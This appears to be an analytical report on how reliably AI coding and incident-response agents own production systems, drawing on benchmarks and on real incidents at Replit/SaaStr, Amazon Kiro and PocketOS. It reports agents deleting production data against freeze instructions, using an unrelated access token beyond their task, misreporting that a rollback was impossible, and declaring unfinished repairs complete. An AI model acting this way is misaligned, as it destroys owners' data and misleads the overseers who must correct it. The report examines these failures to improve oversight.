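The tests are a fixed set, so they can't show whether users would want the result, or whether the code is readable and ready for production. They also miss damage to behaviour that no test covers, so the agents probably caused more regressions than the figures show.

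However, some of the failures may be due to faulty tests. Cuadron and Gupta used one model to sort 4,787 failures by cause and another to re-run the doubtful cases. The second model attributed 795 of the failures, about one in six, to hidden tests that were stricter than the instructions or contradicted them. No human has yet reviewed the instructions. But nearly all the failed requests could be met, because another model or attempt passed 4,614 of the 4,787.

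The projects are also much smaller than most production systems, with a median of 424 lines of code when their first chains began. The requests in a chain didn't all depend on one another. The longest sequence in which each request used something an earlier one had added was typically about six steps.

By design, the agents kept no memory between requests. A real team could continue the same conversation, save notes or record its decisions in an instruction file. No human developers attempted the chains under the same conditions, and a person who forgot everything after each request and never heard from users would also break things. The results are therefore good evidence about unsupervised agents without memory, but weaker evidence about agents in a well-run team.

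### Two other benchmarks

Two earlier benchmarks also let an agent's mistakes accumulate. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 98 larger tasks from seven well-known projects in five programming languages. Each task, called a milestone, groups the commits that served one development goal. The agent works on a single copy of the code, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted those it depends on.

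Deng and colleagues measured recall and precision for each milestone. Recall is the share of required new tests that the agent made pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the tests it broke, using the formula (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

For example, an agent that passes 15 of 17 new tests but breaks 30 old ones has a recall of 88%, a precision of 35% (16 ÷ 46) and a score of 50%. The average milestone had 17 new tests and 6,218 tests of existing behaviour. One mistake that stops a widely used file from loading could therefore break hundreds of tests and bring the score close to zero, even though an engineer might fix it in a minute.

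When each milestone started from the developers' code, agents scored over 80%. When the agents built on their own work, the best score, from Claude Opus 4.6, was 38.03%. No agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Recall kept growing through the sequence while precision levelled off, so the agents could still add features but increasingly damaged what was already there.

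These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably score higher. The benchmark also doesn't show why scores were lower at later milestones. Cuadron and Gupta point out that later milestones build on both the correct work and the unnoticed mistakes from earlier ones, so a low score late in the sequence could mean that agent code is hard to build on or that it contained an uncaught fault. Their own comparison suggests that uncaught faults matter more.

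*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can bring an old version of a project up to a newer one. The 100 tasks come from 68 Python projects, and the two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. In each round, an architect agent looks at the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, which a second agent then implements. Each task has at most 20 rounds.

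The main measure, EvoScore, rates the code after every round. A rating of 1 means the code passes all the tests the newer version passes, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means every test that originally passed now fails. EvoScore is a weighted average of these ratings in which each round can count for more than the one before. The weighting is meant to reward code that stays easy to change. For example, one agent might be rated 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds, and another 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Both average 0.5, but if each round counts one and a half times as much as the one before, the first agent scores 0.47 and the second 0.55.

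Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company. But most of the 20 models finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a passing test, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so for more than half.

The regression figures are hard to apply to ordinary use because the instructions forbade both agents to run tests, and an agent that can't test its work will break more. The benchmark ran the tests between rounds instead. The same model also chose the requirements and wrote the code, so a poor result could come from a badly chosen requirement as well as from bad code. And since agents tend to solve the easy requirements first, they may have trouble in later rounds because the remaining requirements are harder, rather than because their earlier code was hard to build on.

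Chen and colleagues also found that the successful solutions of all 20 models scored worse than the developers' on an index of maintainability, which measures the form of the code, such as how many paths run through it. This may be consistent with the finding that checked agent code is nearly as good a foundation as human code, because the chains behind that finding measured whether an agent could complete the next request. Code that is awkward for people to maintain may cause an agent little difficulty, at least for 20 requests.

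| | Cuadron and Gupta | Deng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 280 chains, 140 projects | 98 milestones, 7 projects | 100 tasks, 68 projects |
| How the code evolves | 20 fixed requests in order | Milestones open as earlier ones are submitted | Up to 20 rounds toward a newer version |
| Main measure | Final code passes every test | New tests passed, balanced against old tests broken | Progress after each round, with later rounds counting more |
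| Evidence of regressions | In 23% to 43% of attempts | Precision levels off while recall grows | Most models regress in over three-quarters of tasks |
| What it can't separate | Lack of memory from poor judgement | Poor foundations from uncaught mistakes | Bad code from bad requirements or the ban on testing |

### Tracing what a change could affect

Impact analysis helps engineers predict what a change may break by tracing which parts of a system, and which of its tests, the change could affect. A tool first maps which functions call which others and which tests run them. When somebody edits a function, the tool uses the map to find all the code that depends on it and lists the tests that run that code. The engineer or agent can then run those tests first, which helps in a large project where the full set takes an hour.

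In the cleo example, such a map would have led from the two rewritten decorators to the tests from request 8, if the project had contained them. In one experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests from earlier requests in the code, where the agents could find and run them. For the two models with reliable data, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points from rates already above 92%, so more than half of the remaining failures probably disappeared. Part of the improvement came from the tests' wording, which revealed names and conventions that the next request also relied on.

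More testing doesn't seem to help much without the right tests. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The agents mostly tested what they had built, which isn't always what the request asked for or what earlier requests had established.

Impact analysis can only follow connections that appear in the code. Like a search of the codebase, it would miss the attendance officer's spreadsheet, and the tests it found for the payout job would still pass. It can also miss functions that a program selects by name while running.

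### Missing context or unnoticed mistakes

Premise 2 of the case against agent ownership is that current agents lack contextual knowledge or don't use it reliably. Judging by the chains, agents may instead often have enough information but fail to recognise when their own work is wrong.

Some of the evidence points to missing context. Most of the regressions undid work from a conversation that the agent could no longer see. In an earlier set of runs, Cuadron and Gupta let one conversation continue through the whole chain. Claude Fable 5 completed 65.7% of those chains without a failed request, compared with 36.4% when every request started a new conversation. The difference was between 11 and 16 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of runs used different rules, so keeping the conversation may account for only part of the gap. It also made little difference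 once a mistake was in the code. Claude Fable 5 failed the next request 4 points more often in a new conversation than in the old one, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear difference.

Other results are harder to explain by a lack of context. In at least 43 of 300 sampled silent misses, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in the benchmark, and the last mention of that test before the agent submitted its work still reported a failure.

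The bare failure message contained no facts about the system, so an agent that repaired its work after seeing it already had access to everything it needed but had lacked a reason to look again. Many faults remained after that message. Agents fixed some of these once they were told which tests had failed, so in those cases they had needed more information. Other faults remained even then, perhaps because the agent couldn't solve the problem at all.

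Premise 2 is therefore right about many of the failures, but supplying context would not prevent all of them. The results also give some support to people who reject premise 3 and argue that verification can replace understanding. An outside check improved the agents' results without teaching them anything about the project. But it recovered only part of the loss, and it relied on tests by developers who knew what the software was supposed to do. No test would have reported the payout job's double payments. They would have first appeared on the bank's statement or in a seller's account, after the change had gone live.

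## Knowing the state of a running system and finding the cause of a failure

A service's behavior at any given moment depends on its live state as well as its code. That state includes the load, the current settings, the data, faults in other services and any work people have left half finished.

Suppose the marketplace is moving its sellers' accounts from an old database to a new one, country by country. The code works with both databases, and a setting decides which one serves each country. By Tuesday the engineers have moved France and Spain, and the migration plan lists both as complete. That afternoon the new database becomes slow, so the on-call engineer changes the setting to send French and Spanish traffic back to the old one. Some sellers have changed their bank details since the move, and only the new database has those changes, so she pauses payouts for both countries. She mentions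 the pause in the team's chat and goes home, intending to copy the changes to the old database in the morning.

At 2 a.m. an alert fires because French and Spanish sellers haven't received their money. An agent on call reads the code and the plan, finds that somebody has turned off payouts for two countries whose migration is complete, and turns them back on. The alert clears, but the payout job then reads the old database and sends several hundred payments to bank accounts sellers no longer use.

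The same command would have been harmless a day earlier, when traffic was still on the new database. Beckett (2026) gives a similar example in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* and points out that no single document or dashboard holds the whole state of such a system. Part of that state is in decisions people made a few minutes ago, and part shows only in how the system behaves. The agent could have found the engineer's message and the time the setting changed, but it would have had to compare the two databases to discover the missing bank details.

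### The controller's picture of the system

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a controller is anything that acts on a system to keep it safe, such as a pilot, a thermostat or an on-call engineer. Every controller acts according to a process model, which is its current picture of that system. A thermostat's process model is little more than one temperature reading. If somebody puts a lamp under the sensor, the thermostat will turn off the heating in a cold house even though every part of the thermostat works.

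Beckett uses the idea to explain the 2017 outage of S3, Amazon's storage service. An operator followed a playbook to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing, but mistyped one input and removed far more. Those servers also supported two other subsystems, one of which recorded the location of every stored object in the region. Both needed a full restart, which took hours. The playbook was correct, but the operator was wrong about what the command would do and what else depended on those servers.

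An agent's process model consists of the information about the system in its context window, interpreted using what the agent learned in training. Each measurement describes the system at the moment the agent requested it, and a colleague or the agent's own last command may have changed the system since. The process model can also lack something important, such as the bank details. Even with all the right measurements, the agent can mistake an effect for a cause. People make these errors too, as the S3 operator did, so it helps to look at where in an incident agents make them.

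### Observing

In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* at QCon London in March 2026, Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running at Anthropic, divided incident response into four stages. A responder observes what is happening, works out what it means, decides what to do and acts, then starts again because the action has changed the system. Palcuie called language models superhuman at observing and much less reliable at the other stages.

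Palcuie's best example dates from New Year's Eve, when Claude Opus 4.5 began returning errors to some users and he asked Claude Code to investigate. It queried the last hour of errors and found a failure in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without this problem, so the agent opened several of the failing requests and noticed that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending these requests, and all had started that evening. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts that somebody had created from the same email template at about nine a minute. The other 3,800 had never sent a request. The agent told him that this was fraud and that he should stop looking at the errors.

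Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to the team that runs the API and not called in the account-abuse team that night. The agent did have help. Palcuie had written a file describing how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and the company maintains another that explains its data warehouse.

Another team at Anthropic uses Claude as first responder for continuous integration, the system that builds and tests code before engineers merge it. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening an engineer learned that about 44 tests for a new service weren't running. Claude traced this to a feature flag that somebody had turned on that morning and advised that it was safe to turn off. Three minutes after a colleague turned the flag off, Claude confirmed that the error rate had returned to normal.

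Claude also keeps a file of lessons and reads it at the start of each investigation. One entry records a mistake by the engineer, who drew a conclusion from a configuration file before checking the metrics: "Config tells you what could go wrong; metrics tell you what did." Engineers review and merge most of the fixes Claude proposes, though a separate agent with the engineer's permissions adjusts feature flags during releases.

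The team behind Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells, uses it to investigate alarms from the service that runs it. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's answers were stalling halfway. The agent posted a diagnosis, its evidence and a recommended next step within 13 minutes and 35 seconds. Somarouthu claims that the agent ruled out every competing explanation, but the diagnosis still named two possible causes, a bug or a change in capacity, and an engineer had to choose what to do about them.

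Of this agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. Its Amazon cloud accounts are read-only, so it can't use them to restart servers, move traffic or change settings, and the engineer decides what to do after the diagnosis. With wider access, the percentage would understate the risk, because a responder may run fifty queries to find the cause and then make the failure worse with a single command.

Both posts promote products. Anthropic admits that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time but gives no figure for how often it does. A failed build also mostly inconveniences engineers, so a wrong diagnosis there does less harm than one in a payment service.

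Papapanagiotou and colleagues report an A/B test at Google in which on-call engineers had a new AI tool for some incidents and not for others. The tool gave them one hypothesis about the cause, with steps for checking it. With the tool, they took 10% less time on average to stop the harm. A second tool, which assembles a dashboard for each incident, cut the time by about 44% in the incidents it supports, but the paper doesn't describe how Google made that comparison.

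Google also has a system, Detectr, for failures that no alert covers. It groups complaints from social media, forums and customer support, and reports a possible outage when enough of them describe the same problem. For the payout job, a dozen sellers asking why they had been paid twice would have been a better signal than anything on the marketplace's dashboards.

### Finding the cause

Palcuie's main example of failure involves the KV cache, where Anthropic's servers store intermediate results while generating text. A language model produces a few letters or a word at a time, and each new piece depends on everything before it, so the servers reuse these results to avoid repeating the same calculations. If they lose the cache, they have to process many long prompts again from the beginning, which requires computing power that Anthropic hasn't set aside. On Palcuie's graph of such an incident,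 requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together.

Every time Claude saw this pattern, it concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. The measurements were correct, but the failure had caused the extra requests. More servers would have handled some of the work but left the cache broken. Palcuie corrected the agent six or seven times. He says a note in its instruction file handles this case but not the 99 others in which the agent confuses correlation with causation. A new colleague who reads the agent's explanation is likely to believe it.

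Palcuie gave this as his reason for not trusting language models with incident response. When asked whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, he said no. He was describing the models of early 2026, and his talk contains no success rates.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the same weakness under controlled conditions. They created 90 failures in live test systems and asked agents to explain each failure and then repair it. A language model graded the explanations with a nine-question checklist, and its grades matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. The best agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed 72.6% of the failures correctly and got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of its attempts.

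Every agent diagnosed fewer failures when Clark and colleagues added noise (small disturbances that disappear on their own). The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to that anomaly.

Some of the test failures resembled Palcuie's lost cache. In one, a short burst of processor load made requests time out, and the application retried each one up to 30 times. The retries kept the servers too busy to recover after the burst ended, which engineers call a metastable failure. No agent identified both of its interacting causes, the aggressive retry settings and the shortage of resources. When the fault was a failing disk, the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested checking the disk.

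Claude Code's combined success rate was 28.2% on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks hadn't included, compared with 60.8% on problems from those benchmarks. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the rate was 48.7% on the same 13 problems with noise.

In other benchmarks, an agent receives recorded data and only has to find the cause. The best known is OpenRCA, which contains 335 real failures and 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the best early agent solved about 11% of them. Scores on newer sets are much higher. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which has 754 cases, the best accuracy was 78% on one application and 68% on another. In about three cases out of ten, however, GPT-5 identified the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. An engineer who has to approve a repair needs that evidence, because a short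 summary doesn't show whether the agent reached the cause by sound diagnosis or by a lucky guess.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study that ran five models on all of OpenRCA and sorted their failures into twelve types. The most common types occurred in weaker and stronger models alike, and better prompts alone didn't remove them.

### Deciding and acting

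An agent can repair a system without understanding what went wrong. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, agents repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and the noise. They sometimes did this by recognising a symptom and applying the usual remedy, or by seeing that the failure persisted and trying something else. When the diagnosis was correct, repairs succeeded more often, but still only 68% to 89% of the time.

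This is good news for an owner who only needs the service restored quickly. It also means that a successful repair is weak evidence that the agent understood the cause, and that the fault may return if the agent removed only the symptom.

The right response to a failure depends on the system's current state as well as the cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of moving traffic away from one group of servers, which is low-risk on a normal day but high-risk when the region is at its busiest. Google's agents therefore submit a proposed change to a separate program, which checks current conditions, tries the change in a dry run and can send it to a person for approval. After the repair, AI Operator, the first responder, waits for a set period and finishes its work if the alert has cleared.

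Some alerts can clear while the underlying problem remains. ITBench, a benchmark of incidents from IBM and academic researchers, counted a repair as successful if the alert cleared. Clark and colleagues point out that a program that keeps restarting everything could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems. In the migration example, the alert cleared because the agent had resumed payments to the wrong accounts.

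*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) uses a stricter test. Its 20 tasks involve three realistic applications: an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service. In each task, an agent has an hour to repair the application while simulated users keep sending requests. After the agent stops, the benchmark measures the service for three minutes under fresh traffic. It then restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again, and checks that the repair holds, that protected data is intact and that the agent has changed nothing outside the permitted scope.

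GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate, 64.3%, at its second-highest reasoning setting. Across all settings, it passed an average of 59% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. More reasoning made little difference. For the eight models with the same five settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest. That gain could be due to chance, and the average cost more than doubled.

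The agents usually made their first correct change within minutes. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records, they carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those trials still failed. In 340 of those failures, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes the agent stopped while a queue was still emptying. More often, correcting the setting didn't remove damage the fault had already done, such as duplicate records. The payout job's double payments were damage of this kind.

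Another 329 trials failed a safety check even though the agent had made the full repair. In some, the agent had set a limit correctly and then raised it above the permitted maximum. Agents that changed nothing more after the full repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that kept making changes. Some agents may have kept going because they saw that the service was still unhealthy, so the further changes needn't explain the whole difference.

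Incidents also overlap in real operations. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), about 60 faults arrive within an hour, with around six active at any time. Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. Every two minutes, the agent receives the alert history and has up to 110 seconds to investigate and act.

For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, another third for then locating the cause, and the last third for repairing it. The Marathon-Score is the average over all faults, multiplied by 100. Attempting a forbidden operation halves the score. For example, an agent that links 40 of 60 faults to their alerts, locates the cause of 20 of those and repairs 2 scores 100 × (40 + 20 + 2) ÷ 180, or about 34.

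The best of ten methods scored 41.3, which is low, since an agent that sorted every alert correctly but never located or repaired anything would score 33.3. The agents almost never completed a repair in time, but the benchmark removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. The agents at Anthropic and Kiro took about 14 minutes to post a diagnosis. Tian and colleagues designed the schedule as a stress test, and it doesn't show how the agents would do with a single fault and an hour to work on it.

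| Source | Task | What counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cloud-OpsBench* | Find a cause in recorded data | The correct cause | 78% and 68% on two applications |
| Clark and colleagues | Explain and repair one live failure | Correct diagnosis and a healthy system | 60.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | Repair a live application within an hour | Recovery, lasting repair, no forbidden changes | 64.3% |
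| Tian and colleagues | Handle about 60 overlapping faults | Partial credit for alerts, cause and repair | 41.3 out of 100 |

Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark, DBA-Bench, that compares agents with people, which none of the figures above do. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. The benchmark covers only one kind of database.

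Beckett expects progress here to be slower than in programming. Developers could train models on code because tests show quickly and clearly whether it works. It may take hours to learn whether an operational decision was right, and the result may depend on conditions that nobody can reproduce. The new benchmarks weaken this argument, since they score repairs on live systems without human judges, and Tian and colleagues suggest using the scores to train models. Beckett would reply that a simulated shop doesn't have a real company's traffic, neighbouring systems or half-finished work. An agent trained on such a shop might still learn to check that a service has recovered before it stops work, which would prevent many of the failures that Fu and colleagues recorded.

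### When should an agent call a person?

*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) proposes that agents answer every alert first and page a person only for something new. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, argues that on-call work is shaped by the scarcity of human attention. Teams set their alerts to ignore small changes because waking an engineer for each one would be unbearable. He suggests that an agent could investigate even a 3% rise in response time, close false alarms with an explanation and propose fixes for the rest. Engineers could then sleep, and the occasional page would include the evidence the agent had gathered.

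Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will probably resolve many incidents, but he worries about the ones they can't. Tane expects the agent to recognise such an incident and page someone, whereas Hochstein expects it to attempt a repair, make things worse and try again until it finally pages a person or somebody notices. The engineers then have to understand both a difficult fault and everything the agent has done, perhaps while it is still making changes. They may also be out of practice because the agent has handled all the easier incidents.

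Hochstein treats an on-call agent as a control system. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, so a language model might succeed where a simple script fails. But complex controllers also behave in unexpected ways, and he argues that this contributes to the worst accidents. He doesn't expect better models to solve the problem, because more capable agents may become harder to predict.

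They disagree about whether an agent knows when it is out of its depth. The experiments give Hochstein some support. In the Incident-Arena tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the repair in 595 trials and declared the work complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the 595 passed. Coding agents also report unfinished work as done. Google's AI Operator calls a person if it can't identify a cause, but this wouldn't have helped with Palcuie's cache, because Claude found a cause every time.

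Some evidence also supports Tane. In Clark and colleagues' experiment without noise, an agent called Stratus, using Sonnet 4.6, made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one, so it did detect that its first diagnosis had failed. It eventually repaired about 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. Hochstein could reply that each attempt changed a live system. Stratus can undo its changes and retry, but this is much safer for a server setting than for a bank transfer.

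The Kiro team puts ambiguous questions to models from three providers instead of relying on one model's confidence, and gathers more evidence when the models disagree. This should expose some weak diagnoses, but not those where all three models make the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are plausible because models often fail on the same programming tasks.

No experiment here settles the dispute, because the repair benchmarks would have given an agent that recognised its limits and asked for a person the same score as one that broke something. Tane suggests a two-week trial in which an agent investigates a team's noisiest alert and engineers count how often they reach a conclusion that the agent missed. This would show whether the agent can handle familiar alerts. To test Hochstein's concern, the team would also have to include faults that the agent can't repair with its tools and count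 how many changes it makes before it calls someone.

A company can also decide when the agent must page an engineer, for instance after one failed repair. Google gives its engineers a button that pauses all agents' actions, so that nobody has to compete with them during an outage. Neither measure would have helped with the French and Spanish payouts, because the alert cleared and the repair appeared to work. A rule against reversing a change that a person made in the past 24 hours would have stopped the agent and woken the engineer who knew why payouts were off.

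## Permission, judgement and the destructive incidents

The agent that turned the French and Spanish payouts back on didn't break any rules. The marketplace had put it on call, its account could change that setting, and nobody had told it to leave payouts alone. An engineer who knew about the missing bank details would have had the same permissions but kept the payouts off.

It helps to distinguish four things in such incidents. Ability is what an agent could do with unlimited access, and almost any coding agent can write a command that deletes a database. Permissions are what its credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) allow, and the computer that receives its requests enforces them. Authorisation is what the people in charge of the system have agreed to, usually in a ticket, an instruction or a rule. A competent owner also needs judgement, because an authorised action can still be a mistake.

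An instruction changes what an agent is authorised to do without changing its permissions. If an engineer types "don't touch the live database", the agent's account can still delete it, so the instruction works only as long as the model follows it. Agents also tend to have broader permissions than they are authorised to use, because a narrow account takes time to set up and causes errors whenever a job needs access it doesn't have.

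### Replit and the SaaStr database

Replit offers an AI agent that writes software from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, because Replit had no setting to enforce one. Replit also used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The agent therefore had permission to delete records that Lemkin had told it not to touch.

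The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway (Fortune, 2025). According to what appears to be Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverses changes to the database. Neither SaaStr nor Fortune describes any users who lost service, so the harm seems to have been mostly lost time.

SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal the deletion. But it also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, which is enough to explain a false answer. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion and would have found that it "was wrong". It isn't clear whether he meant the deletion itself or only the claim that it was permanent.

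Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, NDTV reports, promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit began separating test and live databases that weekend and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze.

### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending, reportedly stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* summarises press reports that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it deleted and recreated part of the environment. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention. The Decoder quotes this employee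 as calling the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error", in the form of a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted Amazon about it. According to Amazon, Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that nobody had to give the second approval that such changes normally need.

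Employees also described a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In its statement on Cost Explorer, Amazon doesn't describe what Kiro did or say whether it deleted anything.

### Cursor and the PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered mismatched credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

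To do this, the agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he didn't know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production database and the backups on the same volume.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms no longer had any record of the customers arriving to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

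Crane feared permanent loss when he published his account, before anyone knew whether the rest of the data still existed. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered it all, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The incident still disrupted the firms' customers that weekend.

Crane and Railway disagree about the backups and the token. Crane says Railway's backups disappeared with the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disaster recovery. Crane also says customers couldn't restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, though he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

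Even a narrower token, issued for changing the production system's web addresses, might still have been able to delete its data. Apart from a scheme for third-party apps, Abdelwahab's list includes no token restricted to one kind of operation.

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those commands. Both accounts emphasise others' mistakes. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says little about PocketOS leaving the token where an agent could read it and keeping no recent copy of its data elsewhere. Abdelwahab, whose company sells hosting to people who use agents, emphasises that the agent misinterpreted its task.

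### What a confession is worth

Lemkin and Crane each asked their agent why it had done this, and both answers made headlines. Replit's agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and "panicking" when its queries returned nothing. Crane describes the reply from Cursor's agent as "the agent on the record, in writing". In it, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

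An agent's explanation for a deletion shouldn't count as evidence of its reasons. When a user asks for an explanation, the context window already contains the rules, the commands and their results, so the model can write a convincing apology whatever led to the deletion. It has no separate memory of deciding to run the command.

The explanation may still be true, but Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. It also claimed to have destroyed "months of work" on a project that was nine days old, though SaaStr may have taken longer to collect the records. Cursor's agent confessed to breaking a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that records changes to code, but the rule didn't literally apply because deleting a storage volume isn't a git command.

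The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advises readers to be skeptical of the details that came from the chatbot. The command log is much better evidence of what the agent did, and text the agent produced before the deletion would also be more useful. For instance, an earlier message describing the volume as belonging to staging would support the explanation that the agent had guessed.

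### Was it user error?

Amazon attributes the Cost Explorer interruption to user error, not AI. It argues that the role had more permissions than it should have had, and that the same mistake could have happened with any other developer tool or with an engineer typing the commands by hand.

Amazon is right that the permissions mattered. If Kiro had used a role that couldn't delete the environment, any attempt to do so would have failed with an error, and the interruption probably would not have happened.

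An engineer who knew Cost Explorer well and had the same problem and the same overly broad role could also have deleted the environment, but she would probably have looked for a repair that kept it running, because customers were using the service. Recreating an environment can be a quick way to clear up a tangled configuration, and it is often reasonable in a test system. We can't be sure what she would have done, since Amazon hasn't described the original issue. But if the reports about Kiro are accurate, its choice of remedy was probably a cause of the incident, as well as the overly broad role.

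Overly broad permissions and poor judgement can both contribute to an outage, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company has 10,000 jobs a year on its live systems, and the role used is too broad in 500 of them. If engineers do the work and destroy something in one of every 5,000 jobs with an overly broad role, the company can expect an outage about once in ten years. If agents do the work and destroy something in one of every 500 of those jobs, it can expect an outage about once a year. Correcting all the roles would prevent all these outages, while giving the agents the engineers' judgement would prevent nine out of ten.

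As with the outdated wiki page in March 2026, Amazon has a commercial interest in blaming something other than its AI. But its argument has practical merit, because a company can correct a role's permissions far more easily than a model's judgement. If Amazon had blamed only the agent and left the role unchanged, a tired engineer using the same permissions might have caused another outage.

Amazon also introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that colleagues review who gets access, which would fit Amazon's explanation. It could also mean that they review what people and agents do with that access, which would add a check on judgement.

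The same two tests give similar results in the other cases. Separate databases would have protected SaaStr's records from the agent. An engineer might have assumed, as SaaStr did, that the databases were already separate, but she is very unlikely to have run destructive commands after eleven warnings to change nothing. At PocketOS, a token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo. A competent engineer would probably have asked someone about the credentials rather than use a token from an unrelated file to delete a volume she hadn't identified.

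Access control is better at preventing destructive incidents by agents with tasks than by agents that own systems. An agent doing a routine job in staging never needs to delete production data, so denying it that permission doesn't affect its work. An owner sometimes has to delete live data or rebuild a server, so it needs permissions that would be disastrous if used on the wrong machine.

### A human deletion at GitLab

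A human engineer did exactly that on 31 January 2017 at GitLab, a company that hosts code. The site had a main database and a standby copy on a second server. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that spam and a faulty deletion job put so much load on the main database that the standby fell behind, so the engineers had to erase the standby's data and copy everything again.

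The copying program seemed to hang. At about 11:30 p.m., an engineer suspected that files from an earlier attempt were in the way and decided to erase the standby's data again, but ran the command on the main server. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone.

GitLab's daily backups turned out not to exist. The backup program had been failing because it was the wrong version for the database, and the receiving mail server had rejected the emails reporting the failures. The company restored the site from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier for a test. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost around 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

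Human engineers also destroy live data, and this one did more lasting damage than either Replit's agent or Cursor's agent at PocketOS. The engineer had permission to erase the data on both servers, but was authorised to erase it only on the standby. The engineer's failure of judgement was narrower than the agents', since erasing the standby was a normal part of the repair. Cursor's agent may also have been mistaken about which system it was changing, but nobody had asked for any deletion.

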